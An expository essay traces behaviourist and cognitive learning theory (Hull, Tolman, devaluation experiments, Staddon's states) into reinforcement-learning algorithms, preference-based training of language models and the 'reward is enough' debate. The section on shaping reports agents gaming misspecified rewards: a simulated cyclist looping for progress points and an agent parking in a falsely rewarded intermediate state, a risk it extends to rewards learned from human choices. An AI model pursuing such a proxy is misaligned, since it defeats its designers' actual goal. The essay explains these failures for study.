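Hull wanted to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes, he did this with quantities that he placed between stimulus and response and tied to observable events. Habit strength, H, is the strength of the connection between a situation and a response. Drive, D, depends on conditions such as hours without food. After experiments in which rats changed speed abruptly when the size of a reward changed, Hull added incentive, K, which depends on the quality or amount of the reinforcer. Leaving out some other terms, the tendency to respond, E, is

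E = H × D × K

This is enough to produce latent learning. Suppose that by day 10, weak reinforcers such as leaving the maze have given the correct turn a habit strength of 0.8 and a wrong turn 0.5, and that D is 1. Without food, the incentive K might be only 0.1. Multiplying these values gives tendencies of 0.08 and 0.05, which are so close that small random variations will often send the rat the wrong way. One meal raises K to 0.9, and the tendencies become 0.72 and 0.45. The rat then makes far fewer errors, although neither habit has changed.

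Incentive also explains some of the results of an earlier experiment by Elliott, which Ormrod describes. Rats that ran for bran mash, a favourite food, were faster than rats that ran for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day the mash-fed rats got sunflower seeds instead, and they soon became slower than the rats that had always been given seeds. If only incentive (K) had fallen, they should have slowed to the same speed. To explain the extra drop, we need some effect of the contrast with the earlier food, which Tolman would call a disappointed expectation.

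Hull still had to explain how food at the end of a maze could affect a rat at the beginning. He proposed that small anticipatory responses were the link. A rat that eats in the goal box chews, licks and salivates. Parts of this response can occur without food, and conditioning makes them occur in the goal box before the rat eats, then in the last alley and eventually near the entrance. These slight movements produce sensations that can strengthen the tendency to run and serve as cues for the correct turn. Hull could therefore account for much of what Tolman attributed to expectation, using only stimuli and responses.

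Experimenters can try to measure a mouth movement, unlike an expectation. Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed the attempts in 1967 and found no dependable relation between anticipatory responses and the actions they were supposed to cause. In some experiments with dogs, salivation began only after the dog had started pressing the lever, too late to have caused the pressing. Hull's followers could propose that the anticipatory response occurred in the brain instead, but it then became much harder to distinguish from an expectation.

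By this stage, neither side was defending an account without internal states. Hull's theory had three of them in one equation.

### Making the food unpleasant

Tolman's rats showed that food can suddenly bring out something already learned. In an experiment published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson at Cambridge tried the reverse by giving rats a reason not to want a food and watching whether they would still work for it.

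Hungry rats were first trained to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. A second kind arrived in the same chamber whatever the rats did. Some rats pressed for sugar pellets and got mixed-food pellets without pressing, while the others pressed for mixed-food pellets and got sugar pellets without pressing.

Then they made one of the two foods aversive to each rat, without the lever. After the rat ate that food, they injected the rat with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and repeated this until it refused the food. Half the rats became averse to the food they had worked for, and the other half to the free food.

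Finally, they gave the rats the lever again and delivered no pellets of either kind. The rats that had become averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

If training had only strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and pressing, the aversion stage could not have weakened it, because the rats did not press during that stage and so no press had a consequence. Both groups should then have started the test at the same rate and slowed down together as their presses brought no food. Adams and Dickinson gave no food in the test because, if each press had brought a pellet that the rat now disliked, the law of effect could have explained the decline in pressing as ordinary punishment.

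The free pellets rule out another explanation, that illness simply made the rats less active or weakened their general anticipation of food in the chamber. Either effect should have been equal in both groups, because all the rats had been ill and had learned to dislike a food they used to get there. The groups differed only in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked, so the rats must have preserved some connection between pressing and that particular food.

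A follower of Hull might still reply that each lever had come to make the rats anticipate the food it produced. Dickinson and colleagues addressed this in 1996 with a single pole that rats could push left for one food and right for another. After the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had produced it. Both actions used the same pole, so a cue that made the rats anticipate one food could not easily explain the difference.

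Dickinson calls behaviour of this kind goal-directed action. It depends on what the animal has learned about the action's outcome and how much it currently wants that outcome. A habit, by contrast, is a response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's present value. Researchers who design learning programs draw a similar distinction between "model-based" and "model-free" algorithms.

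The experiment is strong evidence against the view that reinforcement only strengthens a response, but it does not refute Skinner, because the illness is also an event in the rat's history that an observer could have recorded. Skinner's account still needs a rule for which past events affect which present actions. The rule has to explain why an illness that followed a sugar pellet reduces lever pressing in one rat but not in another. The obvious rule is that the illness reduces pressing when pressing has produced sugar pellets. We can state this rule without the word "expectation", but it links the action to its outcome just as Tolman proposed.

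### How an action becomes a habit

In 1982, Adams reported that the effect can disappear with practice. Some of his rats had earned 100 pellets by pressing, and others 500. He then made the pellets aversive. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less, as expected, but those with 500 pressed about as much as rats with no aversion to the pellets. The same training had apparently produced a goal-directed action first and a habit later. Tolman had similarly supposed that repetition could narrow a map.

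The reinforcement schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. Dickinson, Adams and David Nicholas found in 1983 that rats trained on a ratio schedule responded to devaluation, but those trained on an interval schedule did not. Pressing faster brings more food on a ratio schedule, but hardly any more on an interval schedule. Dickinson suggested that an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a clear relation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. This would also explain the effect of long practice, because a rat that always presses at the same rate gets little further experience of that relation.

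Long practice does not always produce habits even in rats. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats trained with two levers for two different foods remained sensitive to devaluation after an amount of training that made a single action habitual.

In people, the effect has been hard to reproduce. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to have found it in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but people with three days did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments, including an attempt to repeat Tricomi's, and more training did not produce more habitual responding in any of them. Eva Pool and colleagues tried again in several laboratories in 2022 and also found no reliable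 overall effect of longer training.

People certainly have habits, so the difficulty may lie with the test. An adult who has just eaten too many crisps can stop and think before pressing a key for more. In 2019, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise which key to press for each of several symbols, then changed some of the keys. When participants had to respond very quickly, those with long practice often pressed the old key. With slightly more time, they pressed the new one. A habit may therefore be present without showing in behaviour, so a test that looks only for a failure to respond to devaluation could miss it.

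### Summaries and hidden entities

Psychologists have proposed habit strength, anticipatory chewing and expectations as links between an animal's history and its behaviour, but these proposals are not all the same kind of claim. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew the distinction in a 1948 paper.

An "intervening variable", in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense, only summarises relations between things we can observe. Suppose we define thirst as a number calculated from the hours an animal has gone without water, and use it to predict drinking. If the relation between hours and drinking holds, our statements about thirst are correct, and nothing we find inside the animal could show otherwise. A "hypothetical construct" is an entity or process that we have not observed but might find by other means. Hull's anticipatory responses are hypothetical constructs, so if the mouth movements he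 proposed do not occur, his explanation is wrong even if it predicts running correctly.

MacCorquodale and Meehl accepted both kinds, but they objected when psychologists introduced a term as a harmless summary and later treated it as the name of something in the animal. Tolman's map shows how easily this can happen. In 1954, in a passage that Delmore quotes, they called his maps "metaphors" and complained that his case for them was inadequate, though they granted that his experiments were embarrassing for S–R theorists. When John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel revived the term in 1978, they said explicitly that their map was something in the brain.

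Even an intervening variable is open to a version of Skinner's argument that we can leave out the middle link. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, generalised that argument in 1958 as "the theoretician's dilemma". According to this dilemma, a theory never needs its unobservable terms. If they serve their purpose, they connect some observable facts to others, and we could state those connections directly. If they don't serve their purpose, we should drop them anyway.

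A theorem by the logician William Craig seems to support this. Given a formal theory that separates observational terms from theoretical ones, we can construct another that uses only the observational terms and has the same observational consequences. But the replacement generally has an infinite list of axioms, and we need the original theory to construct it. Hempel also noticed that the replacement leaves out something we use theories for.

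His example was white phosphorus. Suppose a theory says that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30°C. Someone finds a lump that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine, infers that it is probably white phosphorus, and keeps it somewhere cool. The theory does not strictly imply that everything with that smell will burn. If we keep only its observational consequences, we therefore lose the connection between the smell and the fire, which depends on the term "white phosphorus".

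We can reason in the same way about a rat. If it presses less after its food becomes aversive, we infer that it had learned what pressing produces. We can predict that a similar rat will also press less if the food starts to arrive just as often without a press. Experimenters have found this effect too. Hempel rejected the assumption that theoretical terms are useful only for restating known connections, because we can also use them to look for new ones.

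### States as groups of histories

John Staddon, a psychologist who trained at Harvard in the early 1960s, developed theoretical behaviourism, a version of behaviourism that treats internal states as legitimate. It has some precedent in Skinner, who said in his William James Lectures that a response too weak to appear is a useful scientific construct.

Staddon defined a state as a complete group of equivalent histories. Two histories are equivalent if, whenever the same sequence of events follows both, the learner is just as likely to make each response in one case as in the other. A rat is in a certain state if its history belongs to the group that defines that state.

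We can rewrite any law about histories in terms of these states. The present response depends only on the state, because equivalent histories lead to the same response by definition (x can be empty). The next state depends only on the present state and the next event, e. To see why, suppose that h and h′ are equivalent and that e follows both. Any future x that comes after e is also part of a longer future, e then x, that comes after h or h′. Since h and h′ agree on every future, they agree on that one. So h followed by e is equivalent to h′ followed by e. We now have two rules:

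response probabilities = g(state)

next state = u(state, event)

Together, these rules give the same predictions as the original law. We can also turn a law about such states back into a law about complete histories by starting from the first state and applying u to each event in turn. Anyone who accepts a law about complete histories has therefore also accepted states in this sense, so Skinner and his critics have nothing to disagree about at this level.

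Two animals can behave identically while in different internal states. Adams's rats all pressed the lever before the pellets became aversive, but those with 500 rewarded presses later responded to the aversion differently from the others. A rat that has never learned to press and a rat whose pressing has been extinguished may both ignore the lever, but if pressing then brings food, the second rat will usually learn faster.

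Rewriting histories as internal states requires no new assumptions, so it may not simplify the explanation. Over 20 trials, each with or without food, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If a rat's behaviour depends only on whether the last trial brought food, two states are enough. If it depends on how many of the trials brought food, we need 21. But if every sequence has a different effect on some future response, we need a separate state for each sequence, and a description in terms of states is no simpler than one in terms of histories.

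A compact set of states also lets us predict cases we have not tried. Suppose a rat has learned ten actions that all produce the same food. If its state includes what each action produces and, separately, how much it wants the food, then making the food aversive should reduce all ten actions. If its state included only a separate strength for each action, we would have to test the effect on each one. The prediction can fail, as it did for Adams's overtrained rats, in which case the state needs another component.

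In practice, no one can identify an animal's state by testing every possible future, because each test adds to the animal's history and changes its state. Adams could not devalue a rat's food after 100 rewarded presses, then return the same rat to its earlier condition and test it after 500. Experimenters therefore compare groups of animals with similar training and assume that those within a group are in roughly the same state. They always have to infer which state a real animal is in, even though the grouping of histories that defines a state is exact.

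A state in Staddon's sense also does not identify a mechanism. If Hull's anticipatory responses and Tolman's expectations led to the same behaviour after every possible history, they would correspond to the same set of states, and no behavioural experiment could distinguish them. Rescorla and Solomon could test Hull's version only because other people had measured the salivation itself. Testing for an expectation or a map in the same way requires measurements from the brain, or from inside a network if the learner is a program.

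## How reinforcement learning turned the law of effect into algorithms

When the learner is a program, some of its internal states are easy to find because a programmer put them there. *What is So Interesting About Reinforcement Learning?* (Barto, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the common-sense idea that learning means adjusting behaviour to gain rewards and avoid penalties, and traces it to Thorndike's law of effect. But the law does not specify details that a program needs, such as how much a connection should change after each success, or which of a hundred earlier actions should get the credit when the food comes late. The people who filled in these details drew on several sources, of which Skinner's work was only one.

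### Machines that learned by trial and error

In 1948, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine had no instruction for its situation, it would choose an action at random and record the choice provisionally. A pain signal would cancel all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing had no computer to try this on, but other people built learning machines without one. In 1952, Claude Shannon demonstrated Theseus, a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error. Relays under the maze floor, rather than in the mouse, stored the successful turns.

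Marvin Minsky described another machine in his 1954 doctoral dissertation. He had built it from parts he called SNARCs (Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators), which he meant to resemble the modifiable connections between nerve cells. Such machines face a difficulty that he named the credit-assignment problem in 1961. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) illustrates it with a cook who follows a whole recipe, finds that the result tastes bad, and has to work out which step went wrong.

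Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, learned to play noughts and crosses using matchboxes. Each box stood for a position in the game and contained beads, with a different colour for each possible move. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for that position. After the game, the operator added or removed beads in the boxes used, depending on the result. Suppose a box holds three red beads and three blue ones, and a red move leads to a win. If the operator adds three red beads, the chance of drawing red in that position rises from a half to two thirds. This is a very literal form of the law of effect. Its credit assignment was crude, since a bad move in a game that MENACE won also gained beads.

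Few researchers followed this line in the 1960s and 1970s. Barto points out that many who wrote about "trial and error" were actually studying supervised learning, in which the program compares its output with a correct answer and reduces the difference. A reward only evaluates what the program did. In Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto compares a reward to a film's score on a review website, which shows how well the film did but not how to make a better one, so the director has to try something different and see how it scores.

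### Klopf's reward-seeking neurons

Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, revived the older idea. He argued that an adaptive system's overriding goal is to maximise something like pleasure. Many biologists thought that living things mainly try to keep conditions such as temperature within narrow limits, but Klopf considered this only a subgoal. He applied his view even to single neurons. In his theory, inputs that excite a neuron act as rewards and inputs that inhibit it act as punishments, and the neuron adjusts its connections by its own version of the law of effect.

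In 1977, the Air Force began funding a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to find out whether Klopf was right. Andrew Barto joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and Richard Sutton, who had a degree in psychology, soon followed as a graduate student. As an undergraduate, Sutton had been disappointed that most of what he read about machine intelligence concerned learning from examples. He knew from psychology that animals "do things to get rewards", he told Communications of the ACM for its article *A Rewarding Line of Work*.

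Barto and Sutton examined Klopf's theory and rejected parts of it, but they kept his distinction between seeking reward and correcting errors. In 1981, they published a model of Pavlovian conditioning and developed a method for learning to act. They tried the method on a problem that Michie had studied, in which a program moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. The program's only feedback is a failure signal when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of its track.

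### Learning from surprise

In the psychology chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto link the two main kinds of reinforcement learning algorithm to two kinds of conditioning. Algorithms for control, which improve a policy, correspond to operant conditioning. Algorithms for prediction, which estimate value, correspond to Pavlovian conditioning, where one event signals another regardless of what the animal does. They call this a first approximation, because most experiments probably involve both kinds of learning. They also caution that not every similarity is the result of borrowing, since some ideas arose independently in the two fields.

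The most important Pavlovian idea came from an effect that Leon Kamin discovered in the 1960s and called blocking. Suppose a light has regularly come before food, and an experimenter then adds a tone, so that light and tone come before the food together. Kamin found that animals learn little or nothing about the tone, although they would learn that it signals food if closeness in time were enough for learning. According to *Kamin's Blocking Effect*, Kamin explained this by proposing that an outcome the animal already fully predicts does not set off new learning.

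Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. Each signal has an associative strength, V, which measures how strongly it predicts the outcome. After each trial, the strength of every signal present changes by

ΔV = αβ(R − V_total)

Here R is the greatest strength that the outcome can support, and V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The rates α and β depend on the signal and the outcome. The expression in brackets is the prediction error.

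If R is 1 and αβ is 0.2, pairing the light alone with food raises its strength from 0 to 0.2 on the first trial, then to 0.36 and 0.49, and eventually very close to 1. When the experimenter then adds the tone, the total strength is about 1 + 0, so the error is about 0 and the tone gains almost nothing. In animals that have met neither signal before, the same compound starts with an error of 1, and both signals gain strength until each reaches about 0.5. The tone can therefore be learned when the light has not been trained first.

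The formula also predicts that the light and the tone can lose strength even when the usual food still follows. If each reaches 1 in separate training, their total is 2 when they first appear together. The error is then −1, so both should weaken. Experimenters have found this decline, which we would not expect if food simply strengthened whatever signals came before it.

But the rule does not explain why animals are slower to learn about a tone they have already heard many times without consequence. It implies that those earlier trials, which produced no error, should have had no effect. Blocking may also be less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rodents that failed to produce it. The prediction error remained useful to programmers, who did not need it to describe how every animal learns.

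### How value moves back to earlier cues

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot explain one of Pavlov's results. Pavlov's assistant first taught a dog that the sound of a metronome came before food. The dog then saw a black square followed by the metronome, without any food. After ten such trials it salivated at the square. R is 0 on those trials, so under the rule the square cannot gain strength.

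Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference learning solves this by comparing predictions at successive moments within a trial. After each step, the program calculates an error

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

and moves its estimate for the earlier state part of the way towards the new information:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

As before, R is the reward, γ the discount rate and V the estimated value. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The error is positive if the outcome is better than the program predicted, because either a reward arrived or the next state is more promising than expected.

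Suppose a bell comes first, then a light, then food with a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ 0.9, and let the bell and the light both start with a value of zero. On the first trial, the bell's value stays at zero because the light's value is still zero. The light's error is 1, so its value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the bell's error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its value rises to 0.225.

| After trial | Value of bell | Value of light |
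|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The same equations fit Pavlov's dog. If the metronome already has a value of 1, a square shown before it produces an error of 0.9 on its first trial, although no food arrives, and the square's value rises to 0.45. The metronome's value falls to 0.5 because food no longer follows it. This matches the observation that such second-hand learning is hard to maintain unless the experimenter sometimes brings back the food.

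Hull had proposed something similar for rats. He thought the trace an action leaves in the animal fades to nothing within 30 to 40 seconds, and that conditioned reinforcement can bridge longer delays by passing backwards from the goal. Many temporal-difference programs also use fading traces of recent states, an idea from Klopf, so that one error can adjust several earlier estimates. Researchers later found that the activity of some dopamine neurons resembles the temporal-difference error.

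### What came from optimal control

Psychologists had no general method for finding the best possible behaviour, but engineers did. In the 1950s, Richard Bellman and others studied how to control a system, such as a machine or an industrial process, so as to maximise or minimise some measure over time. Reinforcement learning took its formal account of states, actions and rewards from this work, along with the equation that now bears Bellman's name:

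v_π(s) = E_π[Rₜ₊₁ + γv_π(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The value of a state equals the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A temporal-difference error measures how far one actual step departs from this equation.

Bellman's method, dynamic programming, calculates the values from a complete description of the system and needs no experience. It sweeps repeatedly through all the states, updating each state's value from the values of its successors. Reinforcement learning uses only the steps that the agent takes. Rawat finds in simulations that dynamic programming generally does as well or better where it is feasible, but often it isn't feasible. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto recalls a rough calculation that a single sweep would have taken the fastest computers of the early 1990s over a thousand years. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned from more than a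 million games against itself and played at close to the level of the best human players.

Arthur Samuel had used much the same backing-up of values in a draughts program in 1959, apparently without knowing of Bellman's work. The traditions came together fully only in 1989, when Chris Watkins introduced Q-learning. It estimates a value Q for each action in each state:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ max Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

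The maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The agent can then choose the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally tries others.

### Changing the policy directly

A program can also learn without estimating values at all. In policy-gradient methods, it adjusts the numbers that determine its policy, such as the connection strengths in a neural network. Ronald Williams gave the basic rule, which he called REINFORCE, in 1992. For a single action followed at once by a reward, it is

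θ ← θ + αR∇ln π(A | S, θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers and π(A | S, θ) is the probability of the action the program took. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. For a longer sequence of actions, the return that follows each action replaces R.

Suppose there are two actions and the program has a preference score for each, θ₁ and θ₂. The probability of the first action is e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂). Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The program takes the first action and gets a reward of 1. For this rule, the gradient is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for the action taken and −0.50 for the other. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the new probability is

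e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

If the reward had been 2, the probability would have risen to 0.88. With a reward of −1 it would have fallen to 0.27, and with 0 it would have stayed at 0.50.

In this calculation, the gradient depends on which action the program took and how likely that action was. Reward only multiplies the resulting change to the policy, scaling or reversing it. The policy does not receive reward as an input unless the designer makes it one, and the rule does not require the policy to predict or represent reward. A value-learning program, by contrast, estimates future reward by design.

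Most practical versions subtract a baseline, b, from the reward, so the multiplier becomes R − b. If b is the predicted reward, a reward of that size changes nothing, just as an animal learns nothing about the added tone when the food is already fully predicted. In Sutton and Barto's actor–critic method, one part of the program, the critic, learns values, and another, the actor, uses the temporal-difference error as its multiplier. A step from a square worth 0.5 to one worth 0.9 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, which strengthens that step before any food arrives. The critic's estimates therefore serve as conditioned reinforcers, like the spot on the wall that Skinner's pigeon had learned to look for.

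### Learning with and without a model

Q-learning, REINFORCE and the actor–critic method are all model-free, which means they do not predict what state an action will lead to. A model-based agent makes such predictions, so it can compare possible routes before it moves.

Sutton and Barto explain the difference with a small maze. A rat turns left or right at the entrance, then left or right again to reach a box. If it first turns left, the left box is worth 0 and the right box 4. If it first turns right, the left box is worth 2 and the right box 3. Once it has learned the maze, either kind of agent will go left, then right, to get 4.

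Now suppose someone puts the agent directly into that best box, where it finds that the food is worth only 1. A model-based agent changes this one entry in its model, compares the routes again and turns right twice for a reward of 3. A model-free agent still has the old values for both turns because it made neither of them to reach the box, so it will go left, then right, as before.

With Q-learning, a step size of 0.5 and no discounting, the value of the second turn falls from 4 to 2.5 on the first run after the change, but the value of turning left at the entrance stays at 4. The value of turning left falls to 3.25 on the second run, which is still more than the 3 for turning right, and to 2.5 on the third. The agent therefore makes three poor runs before it switches. In this respect, rats that stop pressing a lever as soon as its food becomes aversive resemble the model-based agent, while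 overtrained rats that keep pressing resemble the model-free one.

The same distinction applies to latent learning. If a model-free agent starts with all its values at zero and explores a maze without rewards, every temporal-difference error is zero, so it learns nothing. A model-based agent can still record which turn leads where and use that information when food appears. It learns this part of its model by comparing each predicted state with the one that follows, a form of supervised learning that does not need reward.

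Planning takes time, however, and small mistakes in a model can accumulate over a long route. In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that animals use both planning and stored values, and follow whichever is more reliable at the time. A model is useful early on because an animal can learn single steps quickly, while stored values improve with long experience. This would explain why habits appear after much practice, although it does not by itself show that animals calculate this way.

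### Shaping and its loops

An agent that acts at random may never reach a distant goal, and if it never gets a reward, REINFORCE always multiplies its changes by zero. Skinner had the same problem with a pigeon that had never pecked a spot, and solved it by shaping. Algorithm designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, which they call reward shaping.

Both procedures are called shaping, but they differ in how long the intermediate rewards last. Once Skinner's pigeon was moving towards the spot, it no longer got food just for turning. In reward shaping, the intermediate rewards usually stay in place throughout training, so an agent can go on collecting them without ever finishing the task.

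In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. If each metre of progress earns one point, a loop that goes ten metres towards the goal and ten metres back earns ten points, and the rider can repeat it forever. An equal penalty for moving away would reduce the loop's total to zero. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding intermediate rewards of a certain form, which cancel in this way, does not change which policy is best.

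An agent may also stop at an intermediate point. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment where the agent must pass through a state with negative reward to reach a valuable goal, and then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100, the intermediate state gives −1, and the whole cycle takes 200 steps (our numbers). A full cycle yields 99, or about 0.5 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state +1 because it leads to the goal, the agent can get 1 per step by staying there, while its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

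Not every misplaced reward will do as much damage, because this example depends on a goal that the agent can visit only rarely and an intermediate state where it can stay. Designers can also follow Skinner more closely by starting with easy tasks and making them harder as the agent improves.

### Training language models

Developers first use supervised learning to train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They then often use reinforcement learning to change how it answers. In this stage, the model is the policy. The state is the user's request and the answer so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually comes when the answer is complete.

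For many requests, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The usual method trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

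If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then use these scores as rewards. They usually also penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because the scores become less reliable for unfamiliar answers. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT in 2022, and people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

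Learning rewards from human choices can bring back the problem with intermediate rewards. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream because they like vegetables, or because they want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by what they expect to follow, the standard method can learn the value of each state and use it as the reward. The designer may then unintentionally reward a means as if it were an end.

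When a program can check the answer, developers do not need a reward model. They may give a reward of 1 if the answer to a mathematics problem is right or a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 if not. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model produced a group of answers to each problem, and the training program used the group's average reward as the baseline. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers have a multiplier of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before an adjustment for how much the rewards vary. If all eight are right, the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

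In the simplest version, every token in an answer gets the same multiplier. Rewarding a right answer therefore also makes any mistaken step in it more likely, just as MENACE gained beads for a bad move in a game it won.

Like the law of effect, this method can strengthen only what the learner already sometimes does. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way were more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but that the original models solved at least as many problems when given enough tries. Other researchers reported that longer training on more varied problems did produce new abilities. Both results could be right, since many small changes can together produce behaviour that was extremely rare at the start, as they did in Skinner's shaping.

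### What the field kept and what it dropped

Reinforcement learning kept the main principle of the law of effect, that consequences can select behaviour without anyone specifying the correct action. Skinner's situation, action and consequence correspond closely to an algorithm's state, action and reward.

Reinforcement learning changed what counts as a reward. For Skinner, food is a reinforcer only if it makes some behaviour more frequent. In reinforcement learning, the designer of a program sets the reward in advance, and it remains the reward even if the program learns nothing from it. This avoids any circularity, but we can't tell how something affects behaviour just from knowing that it is a reward.

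Above all, the field dropped Skinner's rule against explaining behaviour by internal variables, mainly for practical reasons. A program can learn from the return of each whole attempt without estimating values, but returns vary a great deal between attempts, and learning is often slow. Value estimates let it learn from a single step. A model of its environment lets it respond to a change before meeting it on its usual route.

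Skinner's argument about the middle link still applies to these programs. If we know a program's starting state, its learning rule, any random numbers it used and everything that happened to it, we can work out its values and therefore its behaviour. But to predict its next move after a million games of backgammon, we would have to carry out the updates, which are calculations on internal variables. These variables also meet Skinner's demand for evidence better than most expectations that psychologists have proposed, because the algorithm specifies exactly how each one arises from experience and affects action.

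This holds for the variables that a programmer has defined, such as the value of a square in a maze. A large neural network also contains many numbers that training has adjusted but that no one has given a meaning. We can use the learning rule to explain how these numbers changed, but not to determine whether any of them amount to an expectation or a goal.

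## The claim that reward maximisation is enough

Programmers gave reinforcement-learning agents value estimates and models to help them learn faster. Some leading researchers have since suggested that designers might not need to build in such abilities, because an agent that learned to maximise reward in a rich enough environment would have to develop them.

Doina Precup set out two related claims in McGill University's lecture *Reward 2022* (2022). The first is Sutton's reward hypothesis, that we can think of every goal as maximising a single reward. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to 2004. The second comes from "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

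Unlike the reward hypothesis, which is about goals, "Reward is enough" is about abilities. A single number might be able to represent every goal even if no agent could learn to achieve most of them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, connect the two claims through John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right and reward can represent every goal, then an agent that could learn to maximise any reward would be intelligent.

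### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) quotes an example that illustrates Silver and colleagues' argument, in which a kitchen robot is rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximise this reward, the robot has to tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where things are and handle them without dropping them. It also benefits from understanding conversation, which may help it predict a mess, and from being able to persuade children to make less mess.

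We can make part of this argument exact. Suppose the robot sees someone put a dirty cup in one of two identical cupboards and close the door. It later gets a reward of 1 if it opens the cupboard with the cup in it first, and 0 otherwise. It can't leave a mark or wait beside the cupboard. When it has to choose, the kitchen looks the same wherever the cup is. If the cup is equally likely to be in either cupboard, a policy that responds only to the present view will average 0.5, however long the training lasts. The robot can do better only if its internal state depends on where the cup went. If it always gets 1, we can infer, without examining its internals, that it has a memory.

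The environment has to be rich for this to work. If every cup stayed in plain view, the robot could get the full reward without a memory. Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language. They describe it as producing complex sequences of actions in response to complex sequences of observations, to influence other agents and gain more reward.

Skinner thought we could leave such internal states out of the explanation. Silver and colleagues expect reward to produce them, and wrote that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state". Glukhov rightly objects that Skinner allowed for internal states too. But Skinner offered no way to work out from a pigeon's training what its memory must contain. In the cupboard example, we can use the reward and the environment to predict at least one thing the robot's memory must contain.

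### Why an ability pays and how it arises

The cupboard argument begins with a robot that already gets the reward. It explains why a memory would be useful, but not how a robot without a memory would acquire one. Critics had found a similar gap in behaviourism.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the argument circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, so he thought explaining intelligence by reward maximisation merely renamed it. He compared this to the student doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The criticism is only partly fair, because it is not circular to say that the robot needs a memory in one kitchen but not in another.

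Roitblat's better point is that reward can select only from what a learner already does. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but its designers had given it the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move. It could try only what this design allowed.

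Silver and colleagues could answer that natural selection produced an animal's inherited abilities, and they treat reproductive success as one possible reward. But selection also needs variation, which in evolution comes from mutation and recombination.

Glukhov makes a related distinction between improving something and inventing something. One way to protect a message from noise is to send it several times. In his simplified formula, the benefit of sending it N times is

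R(N) = −αf^N − βN

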